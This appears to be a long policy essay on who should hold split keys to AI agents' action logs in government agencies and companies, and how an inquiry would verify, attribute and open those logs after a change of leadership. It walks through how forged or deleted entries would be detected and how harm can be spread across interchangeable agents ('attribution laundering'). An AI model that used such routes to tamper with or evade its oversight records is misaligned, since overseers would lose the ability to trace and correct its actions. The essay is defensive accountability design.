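The rule on unofficial messages would need a much shorter deadline for AI agents. It gives officials twenty days to forward a text, but the licensing agents would take 20,000 actions in that time. A relay can copy each entry within seconds, and the agency could block any tool that bypasses the relay.

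Under the Presidential Records Act, custody of presidential records moves to the Archivist automatically when a term ends, so neither the outgoing nor the incoming president has to agree to the transfer. But the outgoing president has sole custody until the last day, when the temptation to destroy records is greatest. Agent logs need a similar rule, with copies also sent out throughout the term.

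The president's exclusive custody of records is the part of the Act least worth copying. Bates treated it as a reason to uphold the Act because it limits how far Congress intrudes on a separate branch of government, but the head of a licensing agency doesn't have the president's constitutional position. Even OLC accepts that Congress can regulate the agencies it creates, so a law requiring those agencies to send their AI agents' logs to outside custodians would be much easier to defend constitutionally than one requiring the same of the White House.

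## Which institutions should hold the keys

Splitting a key among several holders helps only if no single person can dismiss, order or bribe enough of them. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed 17 inspectors general, who investigate US federal agencies from inside. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". If the licensing agency had divided its key among five officials like these, one batch of emails could have removed all five.

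Four questions help to predict how a custodian will behave under pressure:

- Who appoints the custodian, and who can remove it?
- Who can legally compel it to hand over its share of the key, or forbid it to mention the demand?
- Can it run the technology for decades?
- What would it gain by leaking the record or withholding it?

A poor answer to one question doesn't rule a custodian out, because a key that needs three of five shares can survive two bad holders. It matters more that no three holders have the same weakness. The answers below are typical, but they vary between countries.

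| Candidate | Who can remove it | Who can compel or silence it | Technology over decades | Gain from leaking or withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Its head can dismiss the staff | Its head | Good while it has funds | Hiding its own misconduct |
| National archive | Often the head of government | The executive | Its main job | Keeping its budget and its leader's job |
| Inspector general | The head of government | The executive | Small office | Hiding a scandal that it missed |
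| Court | Hard for anyone | A higher court or a new law | Keeps papers but may forget them | Little, unless the record implicates judges |
| Legislature, majority share | Voters and party leaders | Its own party | Staff change after elections | Protecting its own government |
| Legislature, opposition share | Voters and party leaders | The majority, by changing the rules | Staff change after elections | Damaging the government before an election |
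| AI developer or cloud provider | The agency can end the contract | Governments, often in secret | Strong until the company fails or changes hands | Keeping contracts or hiding faults in its product |
| University or civil-society body | Its own trustees | Courts and funders | Strong in large libraries, weak in small groups | Publicity or material for research |
| Foreign or international depositary | Its own government or member states | Its own government or member states | Strong in a national archive | Diplomatic leverage |

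### Custodians inside the executive

The agency should keep a copy of its log but hold no share of the key, because its head gives orders to everyone who could use the share. An inspector general is more independent but still belongs to the executive. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one. Mike Spector of Reuters reports that Judge Ana Reyes found the January dismissals unlawful because Donald Trump had given neither. But she declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, ruling that they had not shown irreparable harm and that Trump could lawfully remove them again after 30 days.

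The other key holders should refresh their shares as soon as they hear of a dismissal, which would make the departing official's share useless. Thirty days' notice would give them enough time to do this, but they can't rely on it because the president may ignore the notice period.

A national archive has more relevant expertise than any other public body, but its head can be just as easy to remove. Trump dismissed the Archivist of the United States, Colleen Shogan, on 7 February 2025. In *The Nation's Archivist Should Not Be Political*, Clark (2025) writes that he gave neither notice nor cause. The law allows the president to dismiss the Archivist but requires him to tell both houses of Congress why. Three days after the dismissal, the American Historical Association (2025) complained that Trump had not done so, though the Associated Press points out that the law sets no deadline. The Associated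 Press found only one close precedent, from 2004, when the Archivist John Carlin resigned and revealed that George W. Bush's White House had asked him to.

By law, Shogan's deputy automatically took over, but Trump then announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was acting archivist. If the archive had held a key share, that share would have passed to a serving cabinet member. The Senate confirmed a permanent successor, Bradford Wilson, 18 months after the dismissal. The National Archives' *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist* (2026) describes the vote as having strong bipartisan support.

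While Congress was drafting the Presidential Records Act in 1978, the director of the Society of American Archivists testified that protecting the Archivist from removal by the president was "absolutely mandatory". An early draft gave the Archivist a ten-year term and allowed removal only for good cause. According to a court brief by 106 Members of Congress (2026) defending the Act, Congress deleted that provision because it wanted presidential papers to stay under the executive's control and thought the protection might be unconstitutional.

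Such protection is now even harder to enact. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator, without cause. As part of its reasoning, the Court noted that when Congress created the first departments in 1789, it specified what would happen to an official's documents if the president removed that official. The Court took this as evidence that Congress already accepted the president's power to remove officials.

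The archive's dependence on the executive also affects smaller decisions. In April 2026 historians asked the National Archives to promise not to destroy presidential records while they sued over the 1978 Act. The Justice Department answered that it could not yet agree (Sneed, *Historians suing Trump administration say National Archives won't commit*). The Archives also advises agencies on which AI material they have to keep. Under its August 2026 guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). If the Archives held the only key to AI agents' logs, one appointment could affect both what agencies preserve and who can read it.

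Career archivists do sometimes resist. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted a sword from the Eisenhower Presidential Library as a gift for King Charles. The Week's *Museum head ousted after Trump sword gift denial* reports that the library's director, Todd Arrington, refused because the law required him to preserve Eisenhower's sword for the American people. He resigned, and later told CBS News that his choice had been "Resign — or be fired", apparently because officials no longer trusted him with confidential information, including about the sword. Refusing protects a sword fairly well, because people would notice if a new director gave it away, but it does less to protect a key share, which a new director could copy without anyone noticing.

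### Courts and legislatures

Federal judges with life tenure are harder to dismiss than executive branch officials, and the June 2026 ruling didn't affect them because it concerned those officials. The ruling left open whether the president can remove judges who lack life tenure, such as those on the Tax Court. A share should therefore go to a court whose judges the executive clearly can't dismiss.

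The main weakness of courts as custodians is neglect. American judges often seal surveillance orders for a limited time and then forget them, so the seal becomes permanent. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) credits this observation to Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, who also noted that the sealed papers are scattered across courthouses nationwide. A court could forget a key share in the same way, so it should take part in the regular test decryptions. The court holding a share shouldn't also rule on requests to open the record, since it would be judging whether to use its own share.

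A legislature has a strong claim to oversee the executive, but its majority often belongs to the leader's party, and a new majority may treat a record differently from the last one. In January 2015, after Republicans won control of the US Senate, Richard Burr, the new chairman of its intelligence committee, asked the executive branch to return every copy of the committee's full study of CIA interrogations. The majority and the opposition should therefore hold separate shares of the key.

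Without a key share, the opposition usually has little to bargain with. In a letter from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats on 4 November 2026, Robert Scott, the committee's senior Democrat, reminded AmeriCorps, a federal agency that runs service programmes, that it must tell the Archivist about threats to its records. He could only ask for written assurance by 18 November that nobody had hidden or destroyed any records. If the opposition held a key share, it could open records together with any two other holders, without depending on the agency's reply.

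Elections could also give one party two of the five shares. The majority party could secretly copy its share, lose the election and then receive the opposition's share. The holders should therefore refresh all the shares after every change of control. The law also has to define the opposition. If it gives the share to "another party", a government could set up a friendly party to receive it.

### Custodians outside the government

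An AI developer or cloud provider can run the technology, but governments often secretly compel such companies to hand over data. Frankle and colleagues note that in 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies for data from 57,392 accounts. Courts frequently forbid companies to tell the users, and the companies tend to cooperate because contesting an order costs money. A provider also has commercial reasons to please or embarrass a government customer. Forethought mentions a recent conflict between Anthropic and the US Defense Department that drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. During a dispute like that, people would suspect the company's motives for releasing or withholding anything. A provider can store encrypted copies, but its share of the key should go to someone else.

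The Guatemalan police archive is the best test of whether a university should hold the keys. On 3 August 2018 a convoy of government vehicles arrived at the archive, and officials removed its director, Gustavo Meoño. The National Security Archive reports that the authorities also put more than 50 staff on temporary contracts and moved oversight from the national archives to the culture ministry. In May 2019 the interior minister, Enrique Degenhart, said his ministry and the police would seek more control over the files and threatened to limit foreign institutions' access.

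The University of Texas had been a partner since 2011, according to University of Texas Libraries, and Guatemala's government could not dismiss the university's librarians. But the Center for Research Libraries had described a copy that would grow each year as staff in Guatemala scanned more pages. A hostile government can stop new deposits to a copy held abroad, even if it can't take back the old ones.

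Universities are easier for their own governments to pressure. In April 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands. A library is less independent of the licensing agency than it appears if both depend on the same government for money.

International organizations aren't necessarily independent either. Some of the officials who came to remove Meoño worked for the United Nations Development Programme's office in Guatemala. An organization that runs projects in a country needs the government's cooperation, so a depositary with no projects there would be a better choice. Foreign governments have their own interests. Sweden, Switzerland and Spain helped pay to rescue the Guatemalan files, but the CIA kept the Stasi's index cards on its own foreign spies until 2000.

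### One archive, divided custody or custody abroad

In 1978, the Society of American Archivists in effect argued for one strong public archive under a protected head. A successor would know where to look, and trained staff would maintain the files and their indexes. This is probably the best arrangement for ordinary records in a stable country. For records that incriminate the government, it depends too heavily on one appointment, which American law no longer seems to offer a reliable way to protect.

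Frankle and colleagues want to divide the most sensitive step in setting up their system between institutions. Several courts and other reputable parties, ideally from different branches of government, would create the necessary keys together, and the keys would be sound if even one participant was honest. Forethought makes a political case for a similar division of power. It argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards before they know who would benefit from a coup, and that they can keep each other in check if they agree early enough.

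The third position is custody outside the state, which the Guatemalan project and its partners in Texas put into practice. They had good reason, since the state had denied that the archive existed and later tried to take control of it. Custody abroad protects best against a government that controls every domestic institution, but it raises the most objections.

#### Democratic legitimacy

In the June 2026 ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports his reasoning that only the power to remove them keeps such officials answerable to the president, and the president answerable to voters. On this view, unelected outside key holders, such as university librarians, could obstruct an elected government without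 answering to anyone.

The argument applies much more strongly to regulators than to key holders. The Court's examples of executive power were making rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them. Someone who holds a third of the key to a log does none of these things. The new head of the agency can still set policy, dismiss staff and run the agents. Voters also need the record so they can hold the head accountable. A national commission advised Congress in 1977 that preserving records lets people "judge the conduct of the government".

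American lawmakers may also have a way around the ruling. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could require a commission to have a quorum, or to reach a supermajority that needs at least one minority-party vote. A rule that three institutions must agree before anyone decrypts a log resembles the supermajority requirement. Courts haven't tested that comparison, and the presidency would be a harder case than a licensing agency.

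#### Military and intelligence secrets

A custodian who can't read the record can still expose a secret by revealing that a record exists. Frankle and colleagues give the example of an area with little crime, where news that a judge had approved surveillance might alert a criminal group. Regular checkpoints reduce this risk for agent logs, because the agency publishes them whether or not anything sensitive has happened. But each checkpoint includes the number of entries, and a sudden rise could reveal that an operation was under way.

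For intelligence agencies, governments will also insist on holders with security clearance. The five might be the national archive, the court that supervises surveillance, the majority and opposition leaders of the intelligence committee, and the legislature's audit office. That group could protect the records from a faction that controlled only the executive. If the faction also controlled the legislature, it could hold the archive's, the majority leader's and the audit office's shares, and those three are enough to read everything. Requiring clearance therefore weakens protection at the agencies where misuse could do the most harm.

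#### Foreign leverage

A foreign holder might trade its share of the key for a concession, or the local intelligence service might steal the share. One share reveals nothing by itself, so a foreign holder would need two other holders to cooperate, and the agency needn't give it a copy of the log. The agency can also choose a country with no military or commercial stake in the work. These safeguards are convincing for one foreign share but not for three, since three foreign holders could read the log without any domestic holder's help.

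### Supervising a process that stays secret

Frankle and colleagues wanted the public to be able to check surveillance without learning whom the police are watching. They designed their system for cases in which police ask a judge for an order and then use it to obtain a customer's data from a company:

1. When the judge issues an order, she posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date on which the seal expires. A commitment is a code computed from the document and some random data. It reveals nothing about the order, but anyone can later use it to check that the published version is the original.
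2. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge argument. This is a mathematical proof that the request matches an order, and it reveals nothing else about either document.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that the order covers them.
4. When the seal expires, the public can ask for the order and check it. If the judge has forgotten, the date on the ledger serves as a reminder.

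The courts can also publish totals without pooling their files. Each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders sent to Google, into 12 shares, one for each regional appeals court. The 12 courts then jointly calculate the national total, and no court learns any judge's figure unless all 12 conspire. The United States has about 900 federal judges, and in tests the software added figures from 1,000 simulated judges in under 20 seconds. Creating a proof for a single request took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes.

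The system assumes that courts follow the procedure but that police and companies may cheat. In 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested for forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest. Under this system, a request without a genuine order would have no valid proof. But if the police and the company collude and post nothing, the ledger has no record of the request. Frankle and colleagues can only suggest that judges demand the missing postings when prosecutors use the data in court, so data that never reaches a court would escape this check.

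The licensing agency's key holders could use such a ledger for their own decisions. If they posted a commitment to every request to open entries, the public would know that 640 entries were opened in June but would not learn the applicants' names. The method could also work for secret rules. Goldwasser and Park proposed an earlier version for classified laws in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. If the head of the licensing agency claimed that a classified security rule justified the 40 refusals, the agency would have to show that each refusal matched a rule it had committed to before March.

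#### Giving the legislature access to agent logs

Forethought wants legislators to learn of suspicious behaviour while it is happening. It proposes logging all government use of AI and having software automatically report suspicious actions to a court that handles secret cases or to congressional committees. It also wants the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to have more staff to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers who talk to Congress to have better protection. It suggests adding such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass.

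With automatic reporting, a committee could have learned in March, eleven weeks before the handover, about a list of 40 named applicants. But it is hard to decide who should run the software. If the agency runs it, the agency's head can switch it off or change what counts as suspicious. The legislature could run it on the full log instead, but that requires reading every entry, so splitting the key would no longer protect the applicants from the majority party.

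A compromise would be to run the software at the relay outside the harness, before encryption, and send committee members from both parties only the application number and the type of alert. They could then ask the key holders to open the matching entry. The opposition should receive each alert at the same time as the majority, so that the majority can't suppress it. Legislatures would also need their own technical staff, since Forethought finds that they often lack access and capacity.

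### Five shares for the licensing agency

Suppose the licensing agency gives one share of the key each to the national archive, the registry of the highest court, the majority in parliament, the opposition, and a large university library. Any three of them together can open the record. The archive and the library also store encrypted copies.

The new head now wants the names of the 40 opposition supporters, and the government wants to stop anyone else from seeing the order behind the refusals. As before, the table assumes that each holder the government doesn't already control has a 0.2 chance of giving in and a 0.3 chance of being unavailable to honest readers for any reason.

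| Situation | Shares the government controls at the start | Chance that it can read the record | Chance that it or bad luck keeps others from reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holder captured in advance | 0 | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| Captured executive | 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Captured executive and parliamentary majority | 2 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| The same, and the majority also chooses the opposition's holder | 3 | 1 | 1 |

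The allocation withstands a captured executive reasonably well. The government controls the archive's share and needs two more to open the record. Any three of the other four holders (the court, the two parliamentary groups and the library) can still open it.

If the government also captures parliament, it needs only one more share, while honest readers need a share from every remaining holder, so one frightened librarian or lost device would lock them out of the record. If the majority can also replace the opposition's holder, by expelling members or recognizing a friendly party, the scheme fails completely.

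Giving the national archive's share to a foreign national archive instead would reduce the risk. A captured executive would then start with no shares, and an executive that also controlled parliament would start with one, so each situation would have the risks of the row above it. The change has little downside, because the agency's own national archive can still look after the encrypted copies.

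But a government that controls parliament can also change the law. It could order the court registry and the university to surrender their shares under threat of prison, and forbid them to tell anyone. Four of the five holders would be subject to that law. A constitutional court might strike it down, but only if its judges were still independent, and possibly only after the library had complied.

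Moving three shares abroad would defeat such a law but would let the foreign holders read the log alone. No other division of the five shares avoids this dilemma, because if the holders at home can't block access, the holders abroad must have enough shares to open the log without them. The agency could instead create six shares, three at home and three abroad, and require four to open the log. Neither group could then read it alone, but either could block access.

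For a log that names political opponents, being unable to open it seems less harmful than exposing the names. If the key shares survive, a later government can let its holders cooperate, but once a vengeful government has learned 40 names, the disclosure can't be undone. The answer might be different for a log of military AI agents, if its secrecy allowed an unlawful operation to continue.

### A company's version

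In a company, the natural holders of the key shares are the independent directors, the external auditor, the regulator and an outside trustee. Suppose a hostile acquirer takes over a lender that uses agents to approve loans. The acquirer can replace the directors at once and the auditor soon afterwards, which gives it two of the four key shares. If any two can open the record, the acquirer can read everything, including staff messages it might use to pick targets for lawsuits. If three are needed, the acquirer can't read the record, but it can stop everyone else from reading it by withholding its two shares.

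Using a separate key for each month would be a partial remedy. March's auditor could keep its share of the March key even after being dismissed, and the acquirer's new auditor would receive shares only for later months. The acquirer would then control only one share of the March key, and the old auditor, the regulator and the trustee could open the record together. But all three would have to cooperate, so losing one of their shares would lock the record, as a lost share did in the cryptographers' election. If a second trustee, chosen by employees and creditors, held a fifth share, the record could still be opened after one such loss.

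The holders also have their own interests. An auditor who approved false accounts may not want anyone to read the log, and a regulator may want to hide its failure to act on a warning. Since the June 2026 ruling, the president can probably fire members of dozens of American regulatory commissions at will. A company in conflict with the president should treat a key share held by one of these regulators as the executive's, and should not give the executive another through a state-owned bank or auditor.

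If the company goes bankrupt, the court-appointed administrator takes over the board's share but still needs two other holders. The administrator therefore can't open the whole log to search for people to sue unless a regulator or trustee agrees. The company should pay the trustees in advance for the whole retention period, because an acquirer who can't dismiss them can still stop paying their fees.

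## Opening the record after a handover

On 1 June the deputy head of the licensing agency becomes its new head, and parliament appoints a commission to investigate the March refusals. The agency had prepared well. Witnesses countersigned a checkpoint every hour, two custodians hold encrypted copies of the log, and any three of five institutions can decrypt entries. The commission should run the investigation itself, because the new head may have passed along the list of 40 names.

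### From the freeze to the first decrypted entry

1. Freeze the systems. The commission stops automatic deletion, cancels the old administrators' access, and copies the agency's servers, noting the hash of each copy. The agents can continue on a new server with a new log. On the same day, the commission asks the model provider and the mail gateway to suspend deletion.
2. Collect the checkpoints directly from the witnesses, not from the agency. The latest one, from midnight on 31 May, covers 92,000 entries.
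3. Recompute the root hash from each copy of the log and compare it with the checkpoint. This takes seconds and needs no key, because the hashes cover the encrypted entries. If the library's copy passes and the agency's fails, the commission works from the library's.
4. Reconcile the log with the second writers in both directions. If the agency gave each application a random reference code and left it readable in every system, the commission can match refusals, letters and approvals without learning any names. It finds 640 refusals, 640 letters and 600 approvals.
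5. Publish a list of the gaps before reading anything.
6. Decrypt only what the inquiry needs. That means the 40 refusals without an approval and the instruction they link to, or 41 entries out of 92,000. A sample of the other 600 refusals may help show how the agents treated similar applicants.
7. Log every access, with the reader's name and the reason, in a new log that the witnesses also countersign.

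Before step 4, the commission should write down the claim it is testing and the rule for deciding whether it is true, as Zhao advises auditors to do. Here the claim is that a licensing officer approved every refusal in March. If the commission chose its test after seeing the entries, it could pick one that lets it find its enemies guilty.

Each gap needs its own explanation, starting with whether the agency had promised to record that channel. If it had promised to and then lost the records, Zhao would report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, not as proof of unlawful refusals.

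### Forged entries and old lies

Suppose the new head forges an instruction in a civil servant's name, dated 12 March, in order to blame her. The checkpoint for 11 March covers 11,000 entries, and the one for 12 March covers 12,000.

| Attempt | What the commission finds |
|---|---|
| Insert the forgery among the entries for 12 March | Every later entry moves, and the log no longer matches the witnesses' checkpoints |
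| Overwrite a routine entry from that day | The number of entries is right, but the root hash is wrong |
| Add the forgery at the end with a March date | It is entry 92,001 or later, but entries from 12 March have numbers from 11,001 to 12,000 |
| Rewrite the log and sign new checkpoints with the agency's key | The new checkpoints conflict with the countersigned ones |
| "Discover" an email that never went through the log | The checkpoints can't disprove it, but the stored model traffic contains no such instruction |

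The commission can run all of these checks without trusting the new head, the agency's clock or the agency's signing key, but it needs checkpoints from before the handover, which nobody can create afterwards.

Checkpoints can't expose a lie that was in an entry from the start, such as "automatic rule" in the authority field on 12 March. A head who expects to lose power could also plant an entry in May that incriminates a rival. That entry would have the right position and time, and would pass every test in the table.

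The commission should therefore write that the agency "logged" an instruction on 12 March, not that someone gave the instruction that day. To find out whether the entry is true, it needs to consult the second writers, the approvals and the people involved.

### From an agent's action to a person

An approval is useful evidence only if it identifies the exact action. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an employee approves an email on the authorization server, and the approval records the recipient and the attachment's hash. Zhao counts that email as authorized, but not an email backed only by a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface.

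For the licensing agency, a valid approval would have to name application 20417 and the outcome "refused". An approval to "process today's files" would be too vague. One approval could cover a batch if it listed every application, which may be better than asking an officer to click 640 times, since people stop reading such requests. Even an exact approval does not show what the officer understood or, if several people share the account, who gave it.

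Delegation adds steps to trace, because the order passed through several agents before a letter went out. The record of each handoff has to include the instruction it came from, or no one can trace the letter back to a person. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegation to future work.

Sardianos and colleagues describe how someone could use "attribution laundering", spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents. Suppose three deciding agents share a queue, and if one fails to handle a file, another takes it. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the refusal of application 20417, so a simple test that removes one agent at a time would not identify any of them as the cause.

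Their remedy is to rerun the recorded session with parts removed. Let v(S) be the drop in the probability of the harm when investigators remove the set of agents S, and let A be all the agents. They then calculate

ρ = (v(A) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(A)

With three interchangeable agents, v(A) is 1 and each agent's own effect is 0, so ρ = 1, meaning that the agents caused the harm in combination. If the three instead worked in sequence and each could have stopped the refusal, each agent's own effect would be 1, and ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2.

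Investigators can also keep the two idle agents inactive, as they actually were, and then remove the agent that handled the file. The refusal then disappears, so that agent counts as a cause. Failing to find a cause this way does not prove innocence, because investigators can test only a limited number of combinations.

Removing the instruction is more useful to the commission than removing an agent. Suppose the agents refuse application 20417 in all 100 reruns with the instruction and in 3 of 100 without it. The instruction then raised the probability of refusal by 0.97, with a 95% interval from about 0.90 to 0.99. Sardianos and colleagues would call the instruction a cause only if the lower end of that interval exceeded a threshold the investigators had declared.

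#### Causing, ordering and failing to prevent

The agent that made the decision caused the refusals, but a court can't punish software. The person who ordered the refusals is accountable for that order, and would be even if the agents had ignored it. A technician who loaded the list may have helped cause the refusals without knowing what the list was for.

Failing to prevent the refusals is a separate matter. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts and lists what a human overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. A clerk who saw the refusals on a screen but could not stop the agents lacked at least one of these. An officer who received an alert and could have paused the agents, but did nothing, had a better chance to prevent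 the harm and should bear more responsibility.

Sardianos and colleagues similarly weigh a person's accountability by what that person could foresee and control. They do not let their software reach a verdict, partly because a study found that no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

### What each quality of record can support

Sardianos and colleagues sort findings into four tiers, so that investigators don't claim more than their evidence allows.

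| Tier | What investigators have | What they may claim | At the licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis | The refusals may have followed an order |
| E1 | A sealed record from one second writer, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps on its channels | What the record contains | The agents received a list and then refused the 40 applications |
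| E2 | E1 plus reruns with stated error margins | What caused the harm | Without the list, the agents would almost certainly have granted the licences |
| E3 | E2 plus matching records from second writers in separate organizations | Who the agents were acting for | The order came from the office of the agency head |

They expect most investigations to reach only E1, and warn that naming a culprit on E1 evidence can lead investigators to confidently accuse the wrong person.

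The highest tier an agency can reach depends on what it prepared before the handover. If it sealed nothing, it stays at E0 regardless of the commission's effort. To reach E1 or E2, it must have listed its recorded channels, saved the data needed for reruns and declared its thresholds. E3 also requires standing agreements with other organizations.

Even a well-prepared agency may be unable to meet E2. A rerun requires the same model version, its random settings and every tool result, and a commercial provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since March. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues would withhold the E2 tier.

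Their rule seems too strict for orders, because it would stop the commission from naming anyone once the provider had retired the model. If a government-wide login service and the agency's authorization server both recorded the head signing the instruction, that would be strong evidence of who gave it, even if no one could rerun the agents. The tiers suit claims about harm better than claims about who said what. They are also a proposal by researchers that no court has to follow.

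### Machine-generated logs in court

A court first has to decide whether the log is authentic, meaning that it is what the commission says it is. US federal courts used to require someone to testify to this. Since 1 December 2017, two rules have let a written certification replace the testimony, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2017).

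U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the text of both rules and the drafting committee's notes. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that "produces an accurate result", such as the log itself. A qualified person must certify facts that would be enough to authenticate the record if a witness testified to them at trial. Certifying the log could be difficult if the harness loses tool calls, as SWE-agent does.

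Rule 902(14) covers copied data. A technician certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash. The rule also accepts other reliable methods, which should help if the agency has deleted the original and the library can only compare its copy with a countersigned checkpoint. Under both rules, the other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the evidence, and it may need its own technical expert to do so.

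Certification establishes only that a record is authentic. In the committee's example, a defamation defendant can accept that a printout matches a web page and still deny having posted the statement. The former head could likewise accept that the log is genuine but deny having sent the list. The defence can also object that the log is unreliable or that it contains hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. In a criminal case, the defence can also invoke the right to confront witnesses.

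Waiting does not make the log easier to use in court. American courts had a hearsay exception for statements in authentic documents at least 20 years old. An amendment limited the exception to documents prepared before 1998, because the rules committee feared that large amounts of unreliable electronic data would otherwise be admitted.

#### What a court may infer from missing records

Suppose the entries for 12 March and all copies of them are gone. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act only if a party should have kept the data for a lawsuit that was under way or expected, the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair that harm. The judge may presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell the jury that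 it may presume this, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data.

An agency that let its logs expire after six months, before anyone expected a lawsuit, would therefore face no such presumption. Carelessness isn't enough to trigger it either. In a criminal trial, the prosecution still has to prove the offence, although deliberately deleting records may itself be a crime.

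A handover complicates the inference that deleted records were damaging, because the party in a civil case may be the agency rather than the person who deleted the log. An honest successor could be penalised for a predecessor's deletion. A hostile successor could delete entries made under the old head and invite the public to assume the worst about that person. Custodians' receipts and regular checks can show when the log was last intact, so a court can ask who controlled it after that.

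The European Commission proposed a law that would have let courts presume in some cases that an AI system had caused the harm, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Sardianos and colleagues note that the Commission withdrew the proposal. For the licensing agency, a duty written in advance would be more reliable than such a presumption. The law could invalidate any refusal that lacks a matching approval, so the applicant would not have to prove why the approval is missing.

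### Access by role and purpose

A complete log also makes a purge easier. A government that wanted to dismiss everyone who had worked on the refusals could search it for their names in a few seconds.

Germany faced this problem with the surviving Stasi files and responded with the Stasi Records Act of 1991. Most archive laws keep personal files closed for decades. The Act opened the Stasi files while the people in them were still alive, but it forbids any use it does not expressly permit, as Bundesregierung's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), a German government report, explains. BStU, the office that kept the files until 2021, published the official English translation, *Stasi Records Act* (2017).

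| Who asks | What the Act allows | A similar rule for the agency's log |
|---|---|---|
| A person the Stasi spied on | Their own file, without giving a reason, and the real names of informers | Each applicant's own refusal and the order behind it, without the other 39 names |
| A former Stasi employee | Their own personnel records, and reports they wrote if they have a legitimate reason | A technician's own entries |
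| A prosecutor | Files needed for crimes connected with the regime and certain other serious crimes | The 40 refusals and the instruction |
| A public employer | Whether people in listed posts worked for the Stasi, with their knowledge | Whether a candidate for a senior post ordered the refusals |
| An intelligence service | Nothing about people the Stasi spied on, with narrow exceptions | Nothing about the applicants |
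| A researcher or journalist | Files without personal data, and files on Stasi staff or on officeholders' public roles | Entries without applicants' names |

The Act classifies people separately for each piece of information, so someone can be an informer in one document and a victim in another. The same approach would suit a clerk who processed some of the 40 refusals and objected to others.

Nobody may use information from the Stasi's spying to harm the people it spied on. The main exceptions are the prosecution of the listed crimes, urgent threats to public safety, and compensation or similar claims in which the person's own statements prove false. The archive must check that official requests have a permitted purpose and cover only what that purpose requires, though it checks requests from courts and prosecutors only if it has cause. Officials may not reuse the information for an unrelated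 purpose. The archive must document each access and the reason for it. It must also list who received what and keep that list for at least ten years. Anyone who publishes a victim's data from the files without consent can go to prison for up to three years.

Ordinary people have used the system heavily. *Die Stasi-Überlieferung im Bundesarchiv* (2024) counts about 7.5 million requests, 47% of them from citizens asking to see their own files. The archive still receives about 41,000 requests a year. The Bundesarchiv's *Why are Stasi files redacted?* describes how staff prepare each file and black out other people's data. A commission opening 41 entries could do the same for each one.

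The Act also let employers screen public officials for Stasi links, which shows how hard it is to separate accountability from a purge. The screening excluded activity before age 18 and, in most cases, informers with no sign of activity after 1975. It was due to end in 2019, but the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Neunten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stasi-Unterlagen-Gesetzes* records a parliamentary committee's support for extending it to the end of 2030, four decades after the Stasi's dissolution. A law on agent logs should set an end date for any such screening and make that date harder to extend.

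Germany's rules worked under a government that obeyed them. A vengeful government could repeal such a law, so the agency also needs key holders who can refuse requests to open the record. They can use the law to judge which requests are proper.

Access to the record doesn't by itself give the 40 applicants a remedy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. The commission should send each applicant the reason for the refusal, the name of the office responsible and a form for asking that office to reconsider.

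### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

European data-protection law gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have an organization erase their personal data. This right can conflict with an append-only log, which is meant to prevent anyone from removing anything. Jenkins and colleagues describe a broader form of this conflict, in which the records that make an agent accountable can also be used for surveillance.

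The right has exceptions for data an organization needs for a legal claim or for some public tasks, so the agency could probably keep the 40 refusals while the inquiry lasts. It would have a weaker case for keeping an ordinary applicant's documents for ten years just because they might matter one day.

Three partial remedies are available:

- The agency can keep personal data outside the log. The log then holds only a random reference code and a hash, while a separate database links the code to a name. Erasing the name leaves the log intact, but the outgoing head could erase it too, so custodians need copies of both. They must then delete their copies when a valid request arrives, or someone must destroy the key to that data.
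- It can disclose selected fields, so that an auditor sees the outcome and the approval but not the applicant. This protects privacy without erasing anything.
- It can limit retention, with shorter periods for routine requests.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest a good test for any such design, which is that developers, regulators, courts and the people affected should each be able to answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. They offer these remedies as directions for research, not finished systems.

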